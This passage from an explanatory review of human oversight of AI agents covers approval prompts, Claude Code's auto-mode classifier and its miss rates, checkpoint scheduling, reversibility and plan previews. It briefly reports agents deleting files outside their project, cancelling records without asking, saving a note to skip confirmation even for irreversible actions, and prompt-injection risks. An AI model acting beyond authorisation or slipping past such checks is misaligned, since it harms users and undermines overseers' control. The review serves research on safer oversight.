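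People made better decisions with the fourth design, but they took about twice as long as with the short description and found the task much more demanding. For someone who sees 100 prompts a day, reading time would rise from about 27 minutes to 55. That may be worthwhile for a few serious decisions but would be hard to sustain for every file edit. Half the requests in the experiment were violations, far more than in normal use. If only one request in a thousand were bad, people might soon stop reading the detailed prompt too.

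When coding agents damage files, sometimes the user did not check the action, and sometimes the approval prompt told them too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 identified a weakness without showing damage. User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports fell into both groups).

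Zhong and colleagues trace the second problem to prompts that show a command but not its effect on files. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Even someone who read the prompt carefully could not tell that the script deletes a folder. Public reports over-represent dramatic failures, so we can't use the 105 cases to estimate how often approval fails in ordinary use. But the cases show that getting people to pay more attention would solve only part of the problem.

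The researchers' alternative is a file system that holds back the agent's changes until the user accepts them. The agent can run a command, see which files changed and undo mistakes, and the user reviews the actual result at the end. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other 3, it treated the damage as part of the task, but the user could still reject the changes. This works for files because a computer can keep the old version. Sending an email or leaking a password can't be undone this way, so such actions still need to be approved or blocked beforehand.

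### Permissions that cover more than one action

Products can also reduce prompts by letting one answer cover similar actions in future. Many offer "Always Allow", but for tools that connect an agent to outside services, this often approves every use of the tool. If someone always allows file search so that the agent can find a price list, the agent may later be able to search her entire home folder without asking again.

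Li and colleagues built ConLeash, which offers narrower choices, such as always allowing searches within one project folder. It asks again when the agent goes beyond that limit. Sixteen people tried ConLeash and the usual tool-wide choices. They chose "Always Allow" in 46.3% of decisions with the narrower choices and 13.3% with the tool-wide ones. With ConLeash, 41.9% of the agent's actions ran without a prompt because an earlier answer covered them.

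People were evidently more comfortable giving a lasting permission when they could limit it. The higher share does not show that they chose the right limits, or that they would read the new prompt when the agent went beyond one. Still, this prompt is better timed than most, because it appears when the agent has started doing something the person has not yet agreed to.

Yan tested broader rules with a third group in the simulated day. This group blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that reviewed everything. Before the agent started, participants in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When asked about overreaching actions, they approved 66.8%,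 compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed everything.

Yan describes a gap between expressing a preference and committing to a rule. People liked keeping the final say but did not use it strictly. The approval rates alone are not a fair comparison, because anyone who had chosen "never" saw no prompt, so those who answered were more permissive. The lower overall blocking rate doesn't have this problem, but assignment was not fully random because Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules. Setting the rules also took time, and the group with rules did not reliably spend less total time on supervision.

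### What an automatic check lets through

Auto mode leaves most of these decisions to a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the actions the agent wants to take, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. A quick first stage blocks anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reviews what the first blocked. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

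It is hard to avoid both blocking harmless actions and missing dangerous ones. In Anthropic's tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage reduced the harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but increased the dangerous actions missed to 17%. The miss rates are rough estimates because they are based on only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work does not give the agent permission to overwrite the work's history.

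Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The company's later experiment suggests that few people review commands that carefully for long. With help from outside testers at the safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic has since reduced the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%.

A check can also miss an action because it was designed to catch a different kind of problem. Li and colleagues replayed 50 real sessions from six developers and found 291 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 285 through. In one case, an agent working in one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode treated this as an ordinary file operation. ConLeash caught 278, but its makers had defined what counted as crossing a boundary, and many of the crossings may have been harmless.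 Li and colleagues accept that the two systems have different aims, but people who switch to auto mode can't rely on it to keep the agent inside one folder.

The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its latest models in auto mode, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a harmful software package whose instructions look like normal steps for running tests. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

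On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For routine coding, its evidence supports the change, because a classifier that catches most dangerous commands is better than a person who approves nearly all of them. But the actions the classifier misses run without a prompt, so the person loses the chance to stop them.

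In an update dated 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on the same plans the following week, although its published data came only from Claude Code. Auto mode lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without any check, partly because developers can review and reverse the edits with version control. Many other agents lack this protection. Email has no equivalent, so an inbox agent has more reason to ask before sending, even if its owner has automated nearly everything else.

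## Where in a task should an agent stop and ask?

Auto mode's classifier looks for dangerous actions, but an agent can also ruin a task with a harmless-looking one. If it enters the wrong dates in a hotel search, every later step depends on those dates. People can catch such mistakes by checking the work at intervals. Checking after every step takes a lot of time, while checking only at the end can mean redoing most of the task.

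*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats the question of when an agent should stop and ask as a scheduling problem. It looks for the checkpoints that let a person and an agent finish a task correctly in the least time.

### How people track down a mistake

Their model is based on a study in which eight people supervised three web agents (Manus, ChatGPT agent and Browser Use). Each person did five tasks, such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. In four of the tasks, they checked the result only at the end, which seven of the eight disliked.

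Most people first compared the final screenshot with what they had asked for. If it looked wrong, they skimmed the history and then went through it from the beginning until they found the first mistake. They told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the task from that point. The agent's description often did not match what it had done. In one case, the activity list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9.

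The model needs four estimates for each step: the chance that the agent gets it right, how long a person takes to confirm the work at that point, how long she takes to inspect that one step when looking for a mistake, and how long the agent takes to redo it. Suppose the user last verified step *i* and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time from there is

confirm *j* + P(no mistake) × *B*(*j*) + Σ P(first mistake at *m*) × [inspect *i*+1 to *m* + correct *m* + redo *m* to *j* + *B*(*m*−1)]

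The sum covers every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j*, and *B*(*x*) is the expected time to finish from a verified step *x* if all later checks are in the best places. A check always follows the final step, so the algorithm starts there and works backwards, finding the best next checkpoint for each possible starting point.

In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, the algorithm placed checks after nearly every step when the agent got 70% of steps right, but only one, at the end, when it got 99% right. It spaced the checks further apart when checking took longer, and closer together when redoing work took longer.

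### Does it save time?

The team tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community, who supervised a simulated agent as it shopped online, edited images and played *Overcooked*, a cooking game. Each person supervised every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The agent went wrong at the same point both times.

Tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks, averaging 229 seconds instead of 265. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. People confirmed more often with the checks, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to review.

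How much time intermediate checks saved depended on where the agent made its mistake. They cut the time by about 29% for early mistakes and about 2% for mistakes in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

All the runs in this comparison contained a mistake, so the 13.54% doesn't account for runs without one, where extra checks only add time. The schedules were also designed for an agent that completes only about a third of its tasks without a mistake. With a more reliable agent, the checks would save people less time. Participants compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so the experiment is stronger evidence for checking along the way than for these particular checkpoints.

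### A 12-step example

A simplified version of the model shows where the saving comes from. Suppose a task has 12 steps of 30 seconds, each with a 5% chance of a mistake, and a check takes 10 seconds. If a check finds a mistake, the agent repeats every step since the previous check. (In Zhou's model, it repeats only the steps from the mistake onwards.) A block of *k* steps then takes, on average,

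(30*k* + 10) ÷ 0.95ᵏ seconds

The first part is the time for one attempt, including the check. Dividing it by 0.95ᵏ, the chance that an attempt contains no mistake, accounts for repeated attempts. With a check after every third step, an attempt takes 100 seconds and succeeds 85.7% of the time, so a block takes about 117 seconds and all four blocks take about 467 seconds.

| When the person checks | Average time if checks find every mistake | Average time if checks miss half | Finished tasks with no mistake if checks miss half |
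|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 505 s | 492 s | 73% |
| After every second step | 465 s | 442 s | 73% |
| After every third step | 467 s | 431 s | 73% |
| Only at the end | 685 s | 480 s | 70% |

If checks catch every mistake, checking after every second or third step is fastest. Checking only at the end is slowest because the agent has a 54% chance of completing all 12 steps without a mistake, and must repeat all of them when it fails. If the chance of a mistake per step were only 1%, checking only at the end would take 417 seconds, compared with 412 for checking every third step.

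The example assumes that mistakes are independent and equally likely at every step, and that a repeat is as likely to fail as the first attempt. The most doubtful assumption, which Zhou and colleagues also make, is that people find every mistake they check for. In 5 of the 40 runs in their small study, people failed to identify a mistake. In two of those runs, it was unclear whether the agent's choice of hotel was wrong. In the other three, people could see that the game had gone wrong but could not find the first mistake.

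If checks miss half the mistakes, tasks finish sooner under every schedule in the table, because the agent repeats less work. A missed mistake therefore counts as time saved in a model that measures only time. But more than a quarter of the finished tasks then contain a mistake, however often the person checks.

### Actions that need a check beforehand

As with the timing of interruptions, minimising time is the wrong aim when the agent can't undo a step. If step 5 of the example sends a letter to the school, a check after step 6 comes too late, and repeating the block sends a second letter. The problem grows as agents improve, because a more accurate agent gets fewer checks, possibly only one at the end, but a wrong payment costs as much as before. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and suggest studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is thought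 to be.

These checkpoints also have to let a person examine an irreversible action before it happens, whereas Zhou's checks examine finished steps. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message "records consent too late". *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out that an early irreversible action can also limit later corrections. For example, if an agent rebooking a trip starts by cancelling the old flight, every later step has to work around the cancellation.

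The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, similarly recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the sensitivity of the action as a criterion, and would let developers relax approval requirements once an agent has proved reliable.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. The owner of the inbox can recover a deleted message, for example, but only for some weeks. *POLAR* (2026) describes a research system that scores how reversible each action is and works out the steps needed to undo it, so that a person can inspect them before approving. An agent may also need to stop because it does not know what the user wants. *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) proposes that agents check in at milestones and when something is ambiguous, and that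 they agree with the user beforehand which of these are worth stopping for.

Applied to the inbox, these proposals suggest the following rules:

| Kind of action | Example | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Archiving receipts | At whatever intervals save time |
| Possible to undo for a while | Moving messages to the trash | Before that period ends |
| Impossible to undo, little at stake | Declining an optional event | Beforehand, in one request with similar actions |
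| Impossible to undo, much at stake | Emptying the trash | Beforehand, in a separate request |
| Unclear what the user wants | Sorting bulk mail that may be from a school | Before acting, unless a wrong guess is easy to undo |

Nobody has tested these rules as a set, but they need not produce many prompts. If 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, the agent would stop about once every 125 actions. An email agent would stop more often, because sending messages is a large part of its job.

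### Who enforces the stop?

Instructing an agent to ask before it does anything irreversible may not be enough, because agents do not always ask in time. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) reports tests in which a request could refer to more than one record. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, sometimes cancelled one of the records without asking. In 63% of those runs, it mentioned the other match in its final message, after the cancellation had gone through.

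When a user relaxes approvals as trust grows, an agent that keeps track of those changes may turn a remark about one trivial file into a general rule. *The Memory Trap* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to delete a file created that morning and tells it not to bother confirming. The agent saves a note that this user never wants to be asked for approval, "even for irreversible actions".

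Software outside the agent can hold the action instead. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested a gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited evidence or the user confirmed a second time. In the test, users wrongly accused agents of mistakes, which often led the agents to undo correct work. The gate reduced these reversals by about 72%, and a written instruction to produce evidence first reduced them by about 69%. The gate was only slightly better in this test, but it still works when an agent has accepted the false accusation and is about to act on it.

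### Can an agent learn when people step in?

Another approach is to predict when a particular user would want to intervene. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people across 400 sessions with a web agent they could pause or take over from. People stepped in to correct mistakes, get past web pages the agent could not handle, and state preferences they had left out. Someone buying toothpaste, for example, might think to name a brand only after seeing the agent's choice.

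The researchers sorted users into four styles. Hands-off users rarely intervened. Collaborative users intervened fairly early and briefly, then gave control back. Hands-on users intervened often and took turns with the agent. Takeover users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. The sorting method takes the number of groups as an input, so the study does not establish that there are exactly four styles, especially with only 20 people.

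Guo and colleagues then trained two models to predict, at each step, whether the user would intervene. Training raised their accuracy by 61.4 and 63.4 percentage points, but the gains are large partly because the untrained models were right on only 18% to 24% of steps. People intervened on about one step in seven, so a program that never asks would be right 85.3% of the time, the same score as the better trained model. That model's other published scores imply that it predicted 8 of the 37 interventions in the test and raised 8 false alarms. This makes it more useful than a program that never asks, though it missed the other 29 interventions.

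In a live test, 16 people used an agent that asked for input only when the model predicted they would intervene. Its average rating was 36.8% higher than the earlier version's. Only four of the 16 came from the original group, and the researchers did not assign people to versions at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part. The test also measured opinions rather than how many mistakes people caught.

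Even a perfect predictor of this kind would learn when people intervene, which may not be when they should. If the inbox's owner never looks at deletions, the agent would learn to delete without stopping. Predictions are therefore better suited to adjusting the optional checks than to replacing the mandatory ones.

### Mistakes that agents correct themselves

Interrupting the user as soon as something goes wrong can waste her time, because the agent may fix the mistake on its own. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 recorded runs containing 1,403 mistakes. In one run, the agent typed Seattle's airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the airline's departure field. It recognised the problem at the next step and returned to the airline's site three steps later.

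The agents recovered from 725 of the mistakes, or 52%, without outside help. They recovered from 54.8% in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78. On the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 64.4% of its mistakes and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 43.8%, so a waiting period that suits one model may not suit another.

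Zhou's model assumes that after a mistake everything stays wrong until a person steps in, so it leaves out agents correcting their own mistakes. If agents corrected half their mistakes in the 12-step example, the chance of a lasting mistake would fall to 2.5% per step. Ignoring the time spent on recovery, the best schedule would change modestly, from a check after every second or third step to one after every third or fourth.

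Waiting two or three steps before interrupting seems reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo, but it is hard to know which mistakes will last. Duan and colleagues built a predictor that identified between 59% and 75% of the mistakes from which the agent did not recover, depending on the model. The agent would have received no help with the rest. The study analysed existing recordings without testing any interventions, so it can't show that waiting leads to better results.

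Recovery in this study means only that the agent got past the obstacle. Its mistake may still have done harm. An agent that emails the wrong person and then the right one has recovered, but it can't take back the first email. The case for waiting therefore doesn't extend to irreversible actions.

### A reviewer who tires

The schedules so far treat every check as equally reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, instead models a reviewer whose attention declines as requests accumulate. Software scored 125 actions by a coding agent for risk and sent those above a chosen score to a simulated reviewer. After ℓ requests, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action was

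*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

*C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The share caught then falls to half by the 50th request and stays at one in five from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
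|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer every action was less safe than sending only the riskier ones. But Turan assumed how a reviewer's accuracy falls with fatigue rather than measuring it in people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from this assumption. Anthropic's testers did refuse fewer dangerous commands as prompts accumulated, but the testers missed most such commands from the start, whereas Turan's reviewer makes no mistakes at first. The percentages also come from an unusual set of actions, two-thirds of which needed approval or blocking, so they do not show how often an ordinary agent should ask.

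Suppose that, in the 12-step example, a person catches 80% of mistakes when checking after every third step but only 50% when checking after every step. The finished task would contain no mistakes 88% of the time with four checks and 73% of the time with twelve.

Turan also had a language model label the actions in the roles of three reviewers. The pragmatic reviewer judged 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. If real users disagree as much, no single list of high-stakes actions will suit all of them, and products will need to let people add their own actions to it.

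## Does showing the plan first help people intervene?

An agent that stops before an irreversible step still interrupts its user in the middle of a run. A plan preview lets the user make part of the decision before the agent takes its first action. Because the agent waits, she has no deadline and nothing to undo. If the agent has misread the dates of a trip, she can fix the mistake by changing one line of text, whereas finding it after the agent has bought the ticket may cost her the whole fare.

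The 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans suggests that people use the chance to object. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four kinds of oversight work: setting controls beforehand, planning with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. They stress that oversight can prevent problems, whereas earlier research mostly described people reacting to problems.

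A preview might also help once the run has started, though the evidence for this second benefit is weaker. Someone who has read that step 3 buys a ticket knows when to look up from her other work. Endsley placed this kind of anticipation at the third level of situation awareness.

### Fewer bad actions, but not much better catching

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites. They compared four strategies defined by delegation structure (how the person and agent divide the work) and engagement level (how closely the person stays involved). For example, someone can delegate a trip as a whole plan or one step at a time, and either way can follow every click or check in occasionally.

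The researchers measured how often the agent took a problematic action and how often participants successfully intervened once such an action was visible, and collected participants' ratings, including their trust in the agent. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but participants' ability to correct the remaining ones did not improve as much. No strategy was best on every rating. The clearest differences were in trust, and they depended on the context.

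An invented example shows how prevention and catching can come apart. Suppose that without a preview, an agent takes 40 problematic actions in 100 bookings. Half of them follow from mistakes that a plan would reveal, such as wrong dates, and the user catches 40% of these during the run. The other half are things no plan would mention, such as insurance that a website adds by default, and she catches 10% of those. Now suppose she sees the plan first and corrects every mistake it reveals:

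| | Problematic actions | Caught during the run | Not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 40 | 10 (25%) | 30 |
| With a preview | 20 | 2 (10%) | 18 |

The preview prevents 12 of the 30 uncaught actions, yet her catch rate falls from 25% to 10%. She is as attentive as before, but the preview has removed the easy cases. A preview can therefore be useful even if the catch rate stays flat or falls. However, the remaining problems are the ones she is least likely to notice.

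Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest another reason. The right controls were not enough, because people also had to recognise during the run when their judgment was needed. A plan approved ten minutes earlier doesn't mark that moment on the screen. The lower number of problematic actions also does not necessarily mean that people corrected many plans, since an agent may behave better when it has a written plan to follow.

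### When a wrong plan looks right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) directly tested whether people can improve a plan. It analysed the results of 248 people, recruited online, who all did the same six tasks in a simulation. They worked with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model much weaker than today's. The original plans were flawed for three tasks and correct for the other three.

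The first group could only accept the assistant's work. The second could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. The third could check and correct each action during the run. The fourth could do both. The table shows the share of runs that ended with a correct result.

| Task | Original plan | Neither | Edit plan | Check actions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
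| Pay credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. Editing did help with the currency task, where the plan put two transactions into one step. The assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of the transactions. Splitting the step fixed this, but few participants got a correct result even when they could split it.

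Editing also damaged good plans. On the researchers' five-point scale, the three correct plans started at 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 after people worked on them. The damage was greatest in the alarm task, where people who could edit the plan got significantly fewer correct results. An editable plan therefore needs a way to restore the original, and some participants asked for an undo button.

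Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. In every group, their judgments matched the researchers' assessment only about half the time. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would have done about as well, since half were correct. He and colleagues suspect that the plans' clear, logical structure made them convincing. One participant found planning hard and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

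The researchers counted trust as misplaced whenever a plan was imperfect. That seems harsh for the credit card task, where the flawed plan usually produced a correct result anyway. The currency task is a better test because the original plan never worked. Between 80% and 89% of the people who could not edit that plan still trusted it.

Taking part in planning and execution made the work more demanding and participants less confident, but it did not make them better at judging whether to trust the assistant. Participants were handling other people's errands, with a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Someone booking their own holiday would probably notice a wrong date sooner, but might still miss a fault in how the agent turns steps into actions, which was the problem in the currency task.

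### What an approved plan leaves out

The Japan trip went wrong in a different way. Its plan was correct, but one step required selecting an itinerary, and the assistant often chose one that did not match the request. Editing the plan could not reliably prevent this, because the choice came later. Having participants check actions during the run raised the success rate, but only from 6% to 23%.

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) describes a "goal-plan-execution gap". An agent can fail when it turns a goal into a plan or when it turns the plan into actions. A preview lets the user check only the first step. In He's experiment, 235 of 717 runs with a high-quality plan still produced a wrong result. In about half of these, the assistant chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, such as an amount or a date.

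General wording widens this gap. "Book accommodation" could mean a reservation the user can cancel or a prepaid room she can't, and approving that step allows either. He and colleagues suggest showing the agent's expected action beside each step so that people can see what their edits will do. They also suggest simulating the plan first and letting people check the outcome.

Choices that the plan leaves open are harder to spot because there may be no text to object to. *Plan a week in Japan* does not specify whether to favour the cheapest hotels or the shortest journeys, so the agent has to assume something. People often don't test such assumptions. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), researchers planted a defect in an agent's code and watched how people checked the work. Participants read the code, ran tests and sent follow-up prompts, but did not necessarily examine the assumptions the code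 depended on. One participant said of the available checks, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Naming an assumption in the plan at least gives the user something specific to disagree with.

A plan can also become outdated after the user approves it, which is known as plan drift. A flight sells out, a website shows an unexpected message, or the agent decides that another route would work better. The agent may then do something the user never saw while she still believes it is following her plan. The user may also change her mind. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) lists changing requirements and unexpected events among the reasons to keep people involved. Magentic-UI lets users edit the plan before a run and asks for approval again if its lead agent writes a new one. The assistant in He's experiment did not offer a new plan for approval, and participants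 could not go back to the original once the run had started.

### Keeping the plan current

Plover, a research prototype that operates desktop programs and websites, asks the user to approve every change of plan (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *PLOVER*). The agent begins once she has approved an initial plan. If something goes wrong, she can edit the remaining steps, type an instruction or draw on a screenshot to show which button she meant. Plover then shows the revised plan beside the current one, with a summary of the differences, for her approval. It can revise only the steps that have not yet run, so it can't silently rewrite what has already happened.

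Plover also halts a step if the agent seems stuck, repeating the same actions while the screen barely changes. It then proposes a way to recover, with a short reason. A timeline records each version of the plan and what caused the change. This could make a second approval quicker than the first, because the user needs to read only what is new. If changes come often, it could also make users more likely to approve them without thinking.

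To test the design, the team gave the agent 38 difficult computer tasks to do alone, and it failed to fully complete 26. The first author then reran those 26 with Plover's correction tools, intervening about twice per task. This time the agent completed 17 and made more progress on another 6.

Venkatesan and colleagues describe this as an upper bound on what such repairs can achieve, because an expert on the system made the repairs. They did not measure whether ordinary users would notice the problems. They also compared the repaired runs with the original failures, not with a second unaided attempt, so a few tasks might have gone better on a retry without help. The results show that many failures can be repaired when a knowledgeable person is watching.

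Two of the three tasks that Plover could not rescue involved planning errors that led the agent further and further off course. By the time anyone intervened, fixing individual steps was no longer enough. This is a good argument for showing people the plan first as well as letting them make corrections later, although it rests on very few cases.

The team also examined plans for 25 tasks that Plover ran without a user. On average, 97% of the steps were concrete enough for the agent to carry out, but the plans covered only 62% of the stages in the recordings they were meant to match. The comparison is rough because the researchers produced the recordings by sampling plausible clicks and had a language model guess the user's intention, so a plan that differed from the recording could still have been sensible. Even so, someone can find every step in a plan reasonable and not notice that a stage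 is missing.

Cocoa (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets people change the plan as they learn from the results. It works inside a document editor for scientists, and its design is based on computational notebooks, in which programmers run code one piece at a time. A researcher can have the agent search for papers, pause it, remove the irrelevant ones, and then rewrite the next step based on those that remain. If her edit means that later steps no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them. She can also run the whole plan without pausing.

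Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat interface with the same underlying agent, using questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer, with a median of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for the chat, and nobody rated it lower than the chat. Ratings for ease of use and usefulness did not differ significantly. Participants spent 15.2% of the session working on the agent's outputs in Cocoa, compared with 3.1% asking for changes to them in the chat. They edited about a third of the plan's steps in Cocoa.

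These figures suggest that people will change a plan if they can see what it has produced so far. But the chat had no editable plan, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of updating a plan during the run from the benefit of having an editable plan. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a chat agent that had to show an editable plan before starting would have been another strong comparison. They also measured how well people could steer the agent, not how many harmful actions people stopped, and a bad literature search is easy to redo.

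Seven of the participants then used Cocoa for a week. In the lab, most had given nearly every step to the agent, partly from curiosity and partly for lack of time. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, including important decisions and close reading. A user can build checkpoints into the plan by assigning herself the decisions she doesn't want the agent to make. For a trip, she might let the agent compare flights but choose one herself.

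### Two plans for one trip

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a trip to a conference in Lisbon from 12 to 15 May for less than €900. The agent could present either of these plans:

| Step | Vague plan | Specific plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find flights | Search for direct flights to Lisbon on 12 May, returning on 15 May after 5 p.m. Book nothing yet. Assumes hand luggage only. |
| 2 | Book a hotel | Reserve a room within 2 km of the conference for up to €160 a night, with free cancellation until 10 May. |
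| 3 | Book the best flight | Show the exact flight, passenger name and price, and wait for approval. Then buy the ticket for up to €300. No refund. |
| 4 | Finalise the details | Add both bookings to the calendar. Email nobody. |

The vague plan would suit almost any trip, so the traveller would find it hard to object to. The specific plan gives her several things to correct. If she is bringing a large suitcase, she can change the luggage assumption before the agent buys a fare that excludes large bags. Mittal and colleagues similarly recommend that interfaces organise an agent's work around the user's "mandate", her expectations about how the agent should do the task. But the agent can list only the assumptions it has identified. It might not mention that it assumes she will travel from her home city, when she will be coming from a meeting elsewhere.

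The specific plan also identifies the flight as the purchase she can't reverse and places it after the hotel reservation, which she can cancel. If no suitable room is available, she hasn't yet paid for a flight. The vague plan uses the same order, but it doesn't explain why the order matters or prevent the agent from choosing a prepaid room.

The approval in step 3 is still necessary after she has approved the plan. The agent had not yet found a flight when she read the preview, so she could agree only to a type of purchase. In step 3, she can compare the actual ticket with the limits she set earlier, which is easier than judging it from scratch. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also treats plan previews and step confirmations as separate mechanisms, with confirmations for actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

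At 240 words a minute, the specific plan takes about 19 seconds to read and the vague one about 3. The extra time is reasonable for a trip costing hundreds of euros, but would be excessive for setting an alarm. The added detail may not get her to read carefully. Participants in He's experiment trusted neat plans that were wrong, and a wrong limit could look just as convincing as a wrong step. None of these studies compared vague and specific versions of the same plan, so the advantage of the specific version is plausible but untested.

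Limits also help when circumstances change. Suppose the fare rises from €280 to €340 while the agent is reserving the hotel. Even with three nights at €160, the total would be €820, still under her budget. An agent with the vague plan could buy the ticket without departing from anything she had approved, but the specific plan's €300 fare limit would require it to ask her first. As with other mandatory stops, software outside the agent should enforce this limit.

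Asking her to approve every change would bring back the stream of prompts that the preview was supposed to reduce. A reasonable rule would be for the agent to ask again when a change exceeds a limit, contradicts a stated assumption or adds something she can't undo. A more expensive flight or a prepaid hotel would need her approval, but searching a different travel site would not.

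## How much detail should a display of the agent's work contain?

Between approvals, the user depends on what the product shows her. A log of every click contains signs of many mistakes, but few people will read it all. A one-line summary is easy to read but can leave out the mistakes. Military researchers have studied which kinds of information help someone supervise a robot or a planning system, and more recent studies have tested whether people can find errors in what AI agents display.

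### Actions, reasons and predictions

In a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, divided what an agent can show its supervisor into three levels, modelled on Endsley's levels of situation awareness:

| Level | What the display shows | In the inbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Moving 38 messages to the trash, then emptying it" |
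| 2 | Reasons, and the constraints behind them | "The sender uses a bulk-mail service, and you asked for less clutter" |
| 3 | Predicted outcome and how uncertain it is | "You won't be able to recover these. 70% sure they are newsletters" |

Endsley's levels build on one another, but a display can skip one. Chen and colleagues suggest that the proposed action and the predicted outcome may be enough when time is short. That seems right for someone deciding whether to stop an agent from deleting emails. The warning "You won't be able to recover these" gives them a better reason to act than a paragraph on how the agent sorts mail.

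The model is meant to help people accept an agent's correct proposals and override its wrong ones, not to make them trust agents more. Someone who sees how an unreliable agent works should trust it less. The Army team expected extra information to increase the operator's workload, though software can save her some effort by predicting a plan's likely result.

### Does more information help?

Mercado and colleagues found in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016) that people performed better and trusted the agent more as its display became more transparent, without an increase in workload or response time. Participants gave orders to several unmanned vehicles, and for each mission an agent recommended a first-choice plan and an alternative. The display had three levels of transparency. At each level, the agent was wrong in three of eight missions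 because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review by the model's developers, describes an earlier experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which people identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Participants who could see the sensors' accuracy and the classifier's uncertainty identified more targets correctly, but they took longer to decide and had a higher workload. If someone has to stop an agent before a deadline, this kind of detail could improve her decision but delay it until it is too late.

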